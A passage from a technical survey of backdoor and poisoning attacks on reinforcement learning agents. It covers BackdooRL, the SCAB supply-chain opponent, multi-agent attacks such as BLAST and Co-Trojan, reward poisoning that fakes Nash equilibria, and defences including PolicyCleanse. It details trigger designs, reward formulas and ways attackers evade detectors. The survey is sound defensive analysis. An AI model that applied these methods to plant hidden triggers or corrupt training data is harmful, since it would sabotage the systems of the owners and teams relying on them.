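The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, with the largest drop in the humanoid race. Wang and colleagues write that the victim's losses increased by 4% to 33%, but in that race its losses fell by 31 points because most matches ended in ties. An opponent who wanted to win the race would have done better not to use the trigger. The researchers didn't test a clean agent against an opponent that pauses, so it is unclear how many of the ties came from the backdoor rather than the pause itself.

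Without the trigger, the victim's win rate was within about one percentage point of a clean agent's in three games. In Sumo, the victim won 28.1% of matches and the clean agent won 35.5%. That gap is too large to be chance over 1,000 matches, so a careful buyer might have noticed something wrong.

Longer triggers generally worked better. In the ant race, the victim won 40.9% of matches after a 5-step trigger, 16.5% after 30 steps and 5.0% after 100. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. After the trigger, the victim won 44.2% of matches with a 10% poisoning rate, and still won 26.0% with a 40% rate. That requirement would be an obstacle for an intruder, but not for a developer who controls the whole training process.

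### Why fine-tuning left much of the backdoor

To test a defence, Wang and colleagues recorded 1,000 normal matches for each game and trained the victim on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data). They then measured its win rate again against an opponent performing the trigger.

| Game | Triggered win rate before | After fine-tuning | Win rate without the trigger, before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
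| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

Fine-tuning recovered about two thirds of the lost wins in Sumo, 58% in the ant race and 21% in You Shall Not Pass. In the humanoid race it made the victim worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They don't report how the fine-tuned agents played without the trigger, which would have helped test that explanation. Another 500 epochs changed the win rates by at most about one point.

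They argue that the backdoor remains because normal matches seldom contain the trigger, so fine-tuning strengthens the winning behaviour without making the network forget the losing behaviour. This is plausible, since supervised learning corrects a network only on the situations in its data. But the plateau is weak evidence for it. The extra epochs seem to have reused the same 1,000 matches, and a network that has learned a fixed set of matches will stop improving whether or not they contain the trigger.

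The explanation also doesn't account for the recovery in three games. The same weights produce the winning and losing behaviour, so training on one may disturb the other. Or robots may sometimes stand still in normal play, so some of the matches may have contained something like the trigger. A better test would be to add triggered matches with correct responses to the training data and see whether the backdoor disappears. A later defence does something close to this.

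### A supplied opponent that rewards the victim by losing

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has no control of the victim's training, whereas BackdooRL's attacker has complete control. The victim's owner trains the agent on their own machine against a ready-made opponent they have downloaded. The attacker supplies this opponent, which sees only its own observations and makes only legal moves. Liu and colleagues call the attack SCAB, for Supply-Chain Backdoor.

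The opponent can't edit the victim's rewards, but it can lose on purpose, which gives the victim real rewards from the game. It switches between four modes:

- **Winning:** it plays normally, with a small chance at each step of starting the trigger.
- **Triggering:** it performs the trigger, which in the main experiments means doing nothing for four steps.
- **Observing:** it plays normally and checks whether the victim responds with the target actions, also four steps of doing nothing. A separate network infers the victim's actions from changes on the screen, with over 99.5% accuracy.
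- **Rewarding:** if the victim has performed all the target actions, the opponent plays badly until it has given away a set amount of reward. If the victim gets any of them wrong, the opponent goes straight back to playing normally.

The attacker trains the deliberately bad policy in advance, against opponents that are also trying to do as badly as possible, so that it should lose to almost anyone. The policy avoids the ball in Pong, stops punching and moves its head into the victim's fist in Boxing, and steers into the nearest wall in Surround.

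The reward has to arrive soon enough to outweigh the loss from the target actions. Suppose doing nothing immediately loses the victim one point, and the opponent gives away two points 50 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, those two points are worth $2 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 1.21$, so the victim gains 0.21 by responding to the trigger. If the points arrive after 100 steps, they are worth only 0.73, and the victim does better to ignore the trigger.

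### How well SCAB works

Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on these three Atari games with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and two kinds of network, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) that saw only the ten most recent frames. The table gives the PPO results with the chance of starting a trigger set to 3%. The last three columns show the victim's average return when the opponent spends 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps on the trigger.

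| Game | Network | Trigger success | Return at 0% | At 10% | At 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The abstract reports that poisoning 3% of training experiences activates over 90% of triggered actions and cuts the victim's return by 80%. But the success rate exceeds 90% in only one of the twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network. The return falls by more than 80% in three of the twelve, and only when the opponent spends 30% of its time on the trigger.

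The 3% figure also understates the amount of poisoning. In the published pseudocode, it is the chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play, which leaves about 33 normal steps between triggers. Each trigger lasts four steps, so the opponent would spend roughly 10% of training on the trigger or on losing deliberately, and more if the losing phases are long.

Even so, the attack clearly works. A clean Pong agent had a return of 19.4 against an opponent that kept pausing, compared with 18.9 otherwise, so the losses in the table come from the backdoor and not from the pauses. In normal play, the Surround agent performed the target sequence only 0.7% of the time.

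LSTMs were more vulnerable than CNNs in every comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM is better at connecting the four-step response to a later reward. Forgetting the trigger can't explain the difference, because ten frames can hold both the trigger and the response.

The researchers also trained a network to choose the best moments to show the trigger during training. The victim then responded correctly to the trigger more than 80% of the time in training, but only 12–26% in Pong tests. The network had learned to pick moments when doing nothing did the victim little harm, so the victim did not learn to obey the trigger when doing nothing would harm it more.

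An owner might sometimes notice the attack from training statistics, although Liu and colleagues say this would be difficult. In Surround, matches lasted 48% longer on average under attack, even with a trigger chance of 1%. For the Pong CNN agent, raising the trigger chance from 1% to 5% reduced its normal return from 18.8 to 12.2. However, the owner would need a clean run for comparison and may not have one.

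The supplied opponent is also harder to hide than BackdooRL's victim. It must track its own reward and switch between modes, which Liu and colleagues concede goes slightly beyond what an ordinary neural network can do. A user who inspected the program might find the same kind of explicit switch that Wang and colleagues deliberately removed.

As a defence, they fine-tuned the Surround LSTM agent against normal opponents. Trigger success fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 steps and to 69.5% after 128,000. When the opponent performed the trigger in 30% of its steps, fine-tuning raised the agent's return from 0.7 to 3.1, far below the 9.4 it scored without triggers. Unlike Wang and colleagues' test, this one used new matches, so the slow improvement is better evidence that clean play alone does little to remove a backdoor. But 128,000 steps is very short for an Atari agent (the TrojDRL agents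 trained on 80 million states), so much longer fine-tuning might still work.

### PolicyCleanse: searching for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) defends against BackdooRL by searching for the trigger and then training the agent not to respond to it. The defender can run the suspect agent in its environment and see its rewards, but knows nothing about how the agent was trained.

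The search relies on the observation that a triggered BackdooRL agent keeps failing even if its opponent then does nothing. Guo and colleagues freeze the suspect agent and train an opponent against it in two phases:

1. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for $N$ steps (10 in the humanoid games and 40 in the ant race). Its reward at each step is the negative of the suspect's reward.
2. In the observing phase, the opponent stays still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. If the suspect collapses, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000. If not, it receives a penalty of 1,000.

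For humanoids, a collapse means falling over. For ants, the defender first records $R$, the negative of the suspect's total reward, in 500 runs against an idle opponent. A later run counts as a collapse if its value reaches

$$T = \text{median}(R) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\left(\left|R - \text{median}(R)\right|\right)$$

The last factor measures how much the results normally vary, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation if the results follow a bell curve. The threshold is therefore about four standard deviations worse than the usual result.

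This procedure has a weakness when the trigger is the opponent standing still, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The idle opponent in the 500 reference runs might then activate the backdoor, which would make failure look normal. Guo and colleagues gave their test agents random trigger actions, so their results don't cover this case.

The evaluation covered 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game and type of robot. Because the starting position affects whether a backdoor activates, the method repeats the search with different random seeds and flags an agent if any search succeeds. At least 11.6% of the searches on backdoored ants and at least 36.6% of those on backdoored humanoids found a trigger within 2,000 training iterations. No search found one in a clean agent, and the method classified every agent correctly.

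The hardest cases require many searches. If each search has an 11.6% chance of success, a defender needs about 25 for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. Guo and colleagues found that three seeds were enough in a separate experiment, which suggests that those agents were much easier to catch. The Sumo results are also less impressive than they look, because the backdoored agents fell over in response to almost any unusual behaviour, including that of an untrained opponent.

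### Unlearning what the search finds

Once the search has found a trigger, the defender records matches in which the trigger makes the agent fail. The defender then replaces the agent's bad actions with ones that earn a high reward, found by further reinforcement learning or copied from a clean agent. Finally, the defender trains the agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected matches and ordinary ones.

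Guo and colleagues compared this method with Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning, using the same number of samples. Guo and colleagues' method gave a higher win rate in every game, by at least 3%. This supports the explanation that ordinary fine-tuning is limited by a lack of triggered examples, because the two methods differ mainly in what their examples contain. The support is modest because fine-tuning also helped considerably in the ant race and You Shall Not Pass. The triggers the search finds also often differ from the real ones, so training on them may leave part of the original response intact.

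As in adversarial training, the defender trains an opponent to make the agent fail and then trains the agent on those failures. But the agent stays frozen while the opponent trains, and the defender looks for one planted weakness instead of making the agent robust to opponents in general. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare their results with adversarial training.

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it. Guo and colleagues did this by making the losing policy fail more slowly and running their detector after each adjustment until it found nothing, which took 10–13 rounds per game. The resulting backdoors were at least 19.6% less effective than the originals, and in three of the four games the triggered agent failed about as often as a clean one. They conclude that an attacker would have little reason to evade the detector this way. That is reasonable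 for BackdooRL, which depends on a quick defeat before the LSTM's memory fades, but they tested only one agent per game and one way of adapting the attack.

SCAB may evade PolicyCleanse's search without being modified. Its victim does nothing for four steps and then resumes normal play, whereas PolicyCleanse looks for a collapse that persists over 50 steps. An owner could look for shorter lapses, but clean agents also make brief mistakes, so false alarms would probably increase. Liu and colleagues tested SCAB only against fine-tuning, so nobody has yet shown how PolicyCleanse performs against it.

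PolicyCleanse also has to change the agent's weights to remove a backdoor, which a customer who can only query the model can't do. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead search for triggers with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of opponent moves and spends more time on the ones that hurt the agent most. After deployment, if the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the system simulates several alternatives to the agent's next action and substitutes the best one. They report that this raised win rates from 35% to 53% in competitive humanoid games. The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator while the agent is running, and it can respond only to triggers the search has already found.

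## One compromised member of a cooperative team

A backdoored agent in a competitive game loses its own match, but in a cooperative team it can also make its uncompromised teammates lose. An attacker may therefore need to compromise only one member.

### How one agent's failure spreads

After training, the damage spreads from a compromised agent to its teammates through its behaviour. Team members learn together, so each one learns to guide its actions by what the others do. For example, a soldier in a simulated battle may learn to move when its neighbours move, which usually helps but misleads it if a neighbour wanders off. *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls one agent and uses its behaviour to mislead its teammates. The teammates' observations are real, so a check for doctored inputs would find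 nothing. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) develops a test-time attack of this kind, and the 2025 journal version reports that it also worked on real robot swarms.

During training, the damage can also spread through the shared reward. Most cooperative algorithms use centralised training with decentralised execution, which means that the learner evaluates the whole team's actions during training, but each agent later acts on its own observations. VDN (value-decomposition networks) estimates the team's value as the sum of its members' values:

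$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i$$

Suppose three agents each estimate the value of their current action at 2, so the team's estimated value is 6, but one agent's sabotage reduces the actual return to 0. The error is −6, and VDN applies it to all three estimates. With a step size of 0.1, each estimate falls from 2 to 1.4, including those of the two agents that acted well. Later episodes can correct this if the two agents take the same actions often enough without the sabotage.

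QMIX, another common algorithm for training teams, replaces the sum with a neural network that combines the agents' values more flexibly. Raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, so each agent can pick its own best action without consulting the others.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that larger teams are easier to poison, because a shared value function spreads each false reward across more updates. Their project page describes an attack on simulated crawling robots that normally receive a reward of up to 1 per step for moving well and 1 for reaching a goal. The attacker adds a cube that gives every robot a reward of 100 whenever any of them touches it. The robots stop walking properly and rush towards the cube. A reward this large would be easy to spot, but one robot's contact is enough to corrupt the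 whole team's training. Choi, Cho and Lee leave defences to future work.

An attacker can also poison training without changing the rewards. *Model and Method* describes an untriggered attack that corrupts how some agents' actions are sampled, within a budget small enough for their teammates to mistake the attack for ordinary exploration.

### MARNet and One4All

MARNet, which Chen, Zheng and Gong presented in 2022, was the first backdoor attack on cooperative learners, according to Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has three parts:

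- **Trigger:** the attacker adds a pattern to what the agents observe, such as a change to the map. The pattern can be one that never occurs in the normal task or one that could.
- **Action poisoning:** a separately trained expert model guides which actions the poisoned agents take during training.
- **Reward altering:** the attacker changes the team's reward to favour the agents' worst actions.

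The action and reward parts resemble those of TrojDRL's strong attacker. MARNet puts the backdoor in every team member, and each one misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger.

One4All, by Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), poisons only one agent. Its trigger is a condition on distance, and whenever the condition holds, training rewards the agent for taking a chosen action that makes the team fail.

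These accounts of MARNet and One4All come from Yu and colleagues and from Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, who developed rival attacks. They don't discuss how MARNet or One4All fared against defences. In *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems*, by Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2026), the attacker's agent uses its own actions to trigger backdoors placed in the other agents. Their summaries also need some caution, because both rival papers describe this earlier attack as placing a backdoor in a single agent.

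In that attack, the triggering agent may be out of its teammates' sight, so the attacker first trains that agent to find actions that change what the others observe. The attacker then trains the others to misbehave when they see those changes. The researchers also studied defences but don't name them in the abstract.

### A trigger made of enemy movements

Yu and colleagues' attack and its successor, BLAST, use an enemy unit's movements as the trigger, much as BackdooRL does in two-player games. But only one member of the opposing team has the backdoor, and it has to make teammates without one fail.

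Both papers use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each friendly unit is a separate agent with a limited view. On the 8m map, eight marines fight eight others.

The trigger combines positions and movements. In Yu and colleagues' version, an enemy marine starts 8.8 to 9.0 distance units east of the backdoored marine and almost level with it. The enemy steps west until the gap is 6.1 to 6.3, returns, and repeats both moves. The backdoored agent has to recognise this pattern from five successive observations, which it can do because agents in these teams usually have recurrent networks, as BackdooRL's victim did.

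The trigger is harder to notice than a patch of pixels because none of the five observations looks unusual on its own, but it is also harder to perform. The distance has to fall within a window only 0.2 wide at every step, and the backdoored marine can spoil the pattern by moving. In the experiments, the researchers searched for an enemy already in the right starting position, took control of it to perform the trigger, and then returned control to the computer. Neither paper reports how often such an enemy was available or whether a human player could reproduce the movements.

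### Reversing the reward and misleading teammates

The attacker starts with a trained, clean team and retrains one member while the others' networks stay frozen. In 5% of training episodes, an enemy performs the trigger, and the attacker changes the agent's reward for the next 20 steps. Yu and colleagues build the new reward from two terms. One reverses the team's ordinary reward $R_t$:

$$r_t^e = R_{max} + R_{min} - R_t$$

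If rewards run from 0 to 10, reversing them turns a reward of 10 into 0 and a reward of 0 into 10. The reversed rewards stay within the normal range, which reduces the harm to the agent's ordinary behaviour.

The other term, adapted from Li and colleagues' attack, pays the agent for changing what its teammates do. The attacker calculates it at each step as follows:

1. Save the state of the game.
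2. Let the whole team act normally for one step, and record what each teammate would do next.
3. Return to the saved state. Repeat the step with the backdoored agent's new action, but keep the teammates' actions the same.
4. Record again what each teammate would do next, and count how many choices have changed.

If the backdoored agent is number $k$, the count is

$$r_t^I = \sum_{i \neq k} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{a}_{i,t+1} \neq a_{i,t+1}\right]$$

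where $a_{i,t+1}$ is teammate $i$'s next action after the normal step and $\hat{a}_{i,t+1}$ its next action after the altered one. The teammates' current actions are the same both times, so the backdoored agent must have caused any difference. This is why the researchers call the influence "unilateral". A measure of mutual influence would also reward the agent for reacting to its teammates.

The attacker rescales the count to the same range as the reversed reward and combines the two:

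$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^e + \lambda\, r_t^I$$

Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They say that the attacker can modify some observations and rewards but can't change the network's structure. The method needs much more access than that suggests. The attacker has to control the retraining, run the teammates' policies and have a simulator that can return to a saved state. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the attacker is hired to train the team and could do all this. In the other, the attacker is a participant who contributes a retrained agent.

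### What each reward term contributes

On 8m, clean teams won 95.6% of matches when trained with VDN and 96.8% with QMIX. Yu and colleagues define attack success as the relative fall in this win rate, so their percentages aren't comparable with the action-based success rates of TrojDRL or SleeperNets. Attack success was 91.6% on VDN and 90.7% on QMIX, so the triggered teams won only about 8% and 9% of matches. Without the trigger, the backdoored teams' win rates were 3.7% and 3.9% lower than the clean teams' in relative terms.

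| Reward during the attack | Attack success, VDN | Attack success, QMIX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed reward only ($\lambda = 0$) | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| Both terms equally ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Influence on teammates only ($\lambda = 1$) | 13.2% | 11.2% |

Influencing a teammate achieves little by itself, because the teammate can change its action without making a worse choice. A marine that switches from one enemy to another counts as influenced, even if the new target is just as good.

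Yu and colleagues added the influence term because they worried that reversing the reward might affect only the backdoored agent. The results suggest that this worry was exaggerated. $R_t$ is the whole team's reward, so reversing it already rewards the agent for harming its teammates in any way it can. The influence term still helps, adding 12 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because it gives the agent an immediate signal when a teammate reacts.

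In one triggered match shown in the paper, the backdoored marine left the fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Two of them moved to worse positions or stopped attacking, which exposed the rest to the enemy. The team had been concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time, but it began to move more and attack less. All the teammates died, followed by the backdoored marine.

### BLAST: steering teammates towards failure

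Fang and colleagues replaced the reversed reward with one that directs teammates towards a known failure. The attacker first records many steps of play and finds the one with the lowest team reward. What each agent observed next becomes its "failure observation", $o_i^{fail}$. After the trigger, the backdoored agent earns more when its teammates' observations come closer to these:

$$r_t^{FS} = -\sum_{i \neq k} \left\lVert \hat{o}_{i,t+1} - o_i^{fail} \right\rVert_2$$

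Here $\hat{o}_{i,t+1}$ is what teammate $i$ sees after the backdoored agent's action. BLAST keeps the influence term and again gives both terms equal weight.

The lowest reward may not identify a failure well. In SMAC, losing the battle gives a reward of 0, and under the scoring that Fang and colleagues describe, so would any step in which no enemy takes damage. They don't say how the attacker should choose between steps with the same reward. The failure term alone still reduced the VDN team's win rate on 8m by 84.4%, compared with 16.4% for the influence term alone and 96.7% for the two together.

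The table gives BLAST's results on three maps. The 3m map has three marines on each side, and 2s3z has five units of two types. The poisoning rate is the share of training episodes with the trigger. On 2s3z, the attack period was 40 steps instead of 20. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO in which one network evaluates all the agents' actions during training.

| Map | Poisoning rate | Algorithm | Clean team wins | Backdoored team wins without trigger | With trigger |
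| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8m | 5% | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
| 8m | 5% | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m | 5% | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | 5% | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m | 5% | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m | 5% | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | 2% | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z | 2% | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z | 2% | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

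BLAST improves on Yu and colleagues' 2024 attack, whose triggered teams still won 8–9% of matches on 8m. The improvement in normal play is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. BLAST's 1.6% loss is in reward per match. Its loss in win rate is 2.0%, compared with 3.7% on VDN for the 2024 attack.

MAPPO teams resisted the attack somewhat better, but the backdoor also did more harm to their normal play. On 2s3z, their win rate without the trigger fell by 7 percentage points. An owner who still had the clean team could notice the drop over a few hundred matches.

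Fang and colleagues also tested BLAST in Pursuit, where eight agents try to surround ten evaders. An evader triggers the backdoor by walking around a small square near the compromised agent. The team then caught evaders more slowly. In one match they examined closely, most agents were in poor positions when the attack period ended, so they did not recover immediately. The paper gives only training curves for this task, and only for VDN and QMIX.

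These experiments don't show how much of the damage comes from misleading teammates. A marine that leaves the fight also leaves its team one short, which is a large disadvantage in a three-against-three battle. Neither paper tests a clean team with one idle or missing member. If such a team lost nearly as often as the backdoored one, the backdoored agent's influence on its teammates would matter much less than the papers claim.

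The teammates also could not adapt, because their networks were frozen. *Model and Method* criticises attacks on trained teams for this, because agents that never met an attacker during training may look more vulnerable than they otherwise would. If a team kept learning after deployment, its members might learn not to follow a teammate who leaves the battle. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues ran MARNet or One4All for comparison, so their results don't show which attack is strongest.

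### Three detectors tried against BLAST

Yu and colleagues tested no defences. Fang and colleagues tested three detection methods, but not adversarial training.

They ran activation clustering and spectral signatures on the VDN agent for 8m, using 28,000 clean samples and 950 poisoned ones. Activation clustering sorted the samples into the wrong groups. Spectral signatures gave clean and poisoned samples similar outlier scores. These failures resemble the failure of activation clustering in TrojDRL, although poisoned samples made up more than 3% of the data this time.

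The third method, BIRD, was designed for reinforcement learners. It searches for an artificial trigger and checks whether adding it to the agent's observations causes an unusually large fall in reward. Fang and colleagues applied BIRD to nine backdoored models, one for each combination of map and algorithm. It detected two, the VDN model on 3m and the MAPPO model on 2s3z. They don't report any tests on clean models, so it isn't clear whether BIRD flags backdoored models more often than clean ones.

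Fang and colleagues blame the failures on timing. BLAST's agent misbehaves after the trigger has finished, so the reward doesn't fall while the trigger is present. BIRD may instead have failed to reconstruct the trigger, which takes five observations in the right order. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

They go further and claim that all existing defences assume immediate misbehaviour, but PolicyCleanse, which they cite, looks for a collapse after the opponent has stopped acting. A defender would have to adapt it for teams, but it would test BLAST more informatively than methods that look at one observation at a time. Fang and colleagues also didn't try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning, so their results concern only detection.

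### Co-Trojan: splitting a backdoor among several agents

Several attackers can also each contribute part of a backdoor. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, call their version Co-Trojan. Its agents cooperate on learning and don't have to play in the same game. Each trains in its own environment and shares its policy, and all of them then continue from the average:

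$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze. One attacker trains with an invisible obstacle blocking the left half of a passage, and another with one blocking the right half. Both can still get through, so their policies look normal. A benign agent that learns from both takes a long detour, as if the whole passage were blocked. It does this even in a maze with no obstacle, so the example is really untriggered poisoning.

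The attack splits a trigger among several attackers. They find the directions in which the states visited by a good policy vary most. They call these directions the safe subspace and place the trigger in the remaining directions, where normal states vary little. Each attacker takes a different group of those remaining directions and trains its policy to respond to one fragment $f_i$. The full trigger $f$ is the average of the fragments.

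Gao and colleagues' theorem states that the attackers can split any chosen backdoor so that the averaged policy "accurately" approximates it. It rests on several assumptions:

- Normal states stay within a fixed limit in the directions that contain the trigger.
- The trigger stays within those directions, and triggered states have an average size of at most $B$.
- The policy changes gradually. If two states are a distance $x$ apart, their action probabilities differ by at most $Lx$ in total.
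- The local policies converge to the same optimal policy.

What the proof establishes is

$$\left\lVert \pi(s+f) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(s+f_i) \right\rVert \leq 2LB$$

The left side is the gap between the intended backdoor policy and the one the attackers produce. The bound on the right side doesn't shrink as more attackers join or training continues, so the theorem doesn't show that the two policies become close.

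For an effective backdoor, the limit appears to rule out nothing. Two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2, which happens when they have no possible action in common. A backdoor that replaces one near-certain action with another comes close to that maximum, so $L$ times the trigger's size must be about 2 or more. The proof treats $B$ as an upper bound on the trigger's size, so $2LB$ is about 4 or more, which any two policies would satisfy.

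Averaging also makes it difficult to build a backdoor from fragments that are each harmless. The averaged policy takes the bad action only as often as its contributors do on average. If two attackers and eight honest agents share policies, and both attackers' policies always take the bad action when the full trigger appears, the averaged policy takes it about 20% of the time. If each attacker's policy stays harmless even under the full trigger, so does the average. Further training might change this, but the theorem doesn't describe how. The theorem also assumes as many fragments as averaged policies, so it doesn't cover a system in which most contributors are honest.

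The experimental evidence is more favourable to the attack. Gao and colleagues tested Co-Trojan on the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, using TrojDRL's strong, weak and untargeted forms of poisoning. Agents scored much lower when the trigger was present, with an effect similar to TrojDRL's. The paper presents these results as smoothed training curves, without success rates or the number of attackers, so it is unclear how much the backdoor depended on a large share of malicious contributors.

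Gao and colleagues did not test adversarial training or any other defence. They therefore did not directly test their claim that the fragments are harder to detect than a complete backdoor, although avoiding detection is the reason for splitting the backdoor. They take their definition of the safe subspace from Bharti and colleagues' work on sanitisation. In theory, this sanitisation would remove every fragment of a Co-Trojan trigger, because the attack places all of them outside the safe subspace.

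## Poisoned data that installs a false equilibrium

Poisoning without a trigger is harder when there are several victims. A single learner adopts whichever policy looks best in the poisoned data, but when several agents learn, the best policy for each depends on what the others do.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ is player $i$'s expected return when it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, the combination $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium when

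$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \geq V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'$$

Many multi-agent algorithms search for an equilibrium, so an attacker can steer them by making the target policies look like one. To do this, the attacker must remove every player's incentive to deviate. If one player can still gain by switching, it will, and the others may then have reason to switch too. The attacker also has to eliminate rival equilibria. For example, two cars that meet on a narrow road are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right, so showing the learners that keeping left is an equilibrium doesn't ensure that they choose it.

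### A two-by-two example

Take a one-step game in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one. The attacker changes the recorded payoffs as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the original game, the equilibrium is the second row and second column. The row player would get −1 instead of 0 by switching rows, and the column player would lose 1 instead of 0 by switching columns. The attacker's target is the first row and first column. The table shows the result of every deviation in the poisoned game.

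| Outcome | Payoff | If the row player switches | If the column player switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First row, first column | 0 | Gets −0.5 (worse) | Pays 0.5 (worse) |
| First row, second column | 0.5 | Gets 0 (worse) | Pays 0 (better) |
| Second row, first column | −0.5 | Gets 0 (better) | Pays 0 (worse) |
| Second row, second column | 0 | Gets 0.5 (better) | Pays −0.5 (better) |

The target is the only equilibrium, even if players can choose at random. The first row gives the row player a reward 0.5 higher than the second whichever column the opponent picks, and the first column is likewise 0.5 better for the column player, so either player would lose 0.5 by switching away from the target.

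The two edits change the payoffs by 1.5 each, for a total of 3, and no smaller total change achieves the same margin. The attacker needs $R_{11} \geq R_{21} + 0.5$ and $R_{12} \geq R_{11} + 0.5$, where $R_{ij}$ is the payoff in row $i$ and column $j$. Together these require $R_{12} - R_{21} \geq 1$. This difference was originally −2, so $R_{12}$ and $R_{21}$ must change by a total of at least 3, whatever the value of $R_{11}$.

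An attacker could instead plan for each player separately, as if each player compared only the average payoffs of its own two actions. If the data contain each outcome once, persuading either player takes a total change of 3, so two separate plans can require 6. The plans can also conflict, because raising the top-left payoff by 3 would persuade the row player to choose the first row but make the first column less attractive to the column player. The joint attack changes the two payoffs where a single edit pushes both players towards the target.

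### Making the target action dominant

The same conflict can arise with any number of players. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by making each player's target action dominant, which means that it is the best choice whatever the others do. The attacker edits the rewards in a stored dataset so that

$$Q_i(s, (\pi_i^\dagger(s), a_{-i})) \geq Q_i(s, (a_i, a_{-i})) + \varepsilon$$

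for every player $i$, every state $s$, every other action $a_i$ and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. As in the attacks on a single learner's dataset, $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $\varepsilon$ the margin. The attacker doesn't need to know the learners' algorithm, only that they will never choose an action that another action always beats.

A game in the paper shows how wasteful attacking players separately can be. The first number in each pair is the row player's reward and the second is the column player's.

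| | Column player: action 1 | Column player: action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row player: action 1** | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| **Row player: action 2** | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

Action 1 is already better by 1 for each player, whatever the other does, so an attacker who wants both to choose it needs to change nothing. Suppose the data contain 90 records of each mismatched pair of actions and 10 of each matched pair. A learner that ignores the other player's actions would calculate an average reward of 1.2 for action 1 and 1.8 for action 2. An attacker who treated the players as two such learners would needlessly change each one's rewards by a total of more than 60. The paper claims that separate attacks always require larger changes, but this example shows only that they can.

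Real learners also allow for uncertainty in their data. Wu and colleagues therefore require the target action to be dominant in every plausible game, meaning every game whose rewards and transitions lie within the learners' confidence intervals. They prove that a linear program can find the attack that meets this requirement and changes the data least. The program works backwards from the last step because an action's value depends on what follows. The attack needs data on every combination of actions in every state, without which it cannot succeed against some learners.

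The paper also proves that on some datasets the total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows exponentially with the number of players. A dataset that covers every combination of actions also grows exponentially, because $n$ players with two actions each have $2^n$ combinations. The paper's example of this growth has two actions per player, rewards between −1 and 1, and negligible uncertainty. In it, the attacker changes each recorded reward by slightly more than 1 on average, however many players there are, so the result doesn't imply that larger groups are much safer.

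### Moving the plausible games inside the target set

Making an action dominant is more than an attacker needs if the learners will settle for a Nash equilibrium. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games*, design a cheaper attack for two-player zero-sum games. It uses two sets of games:

- **The unique Nash set** contains every game in which the target is the only equilibrium.
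- **The plausible set** contains every game that the learners might infer from the dataset.

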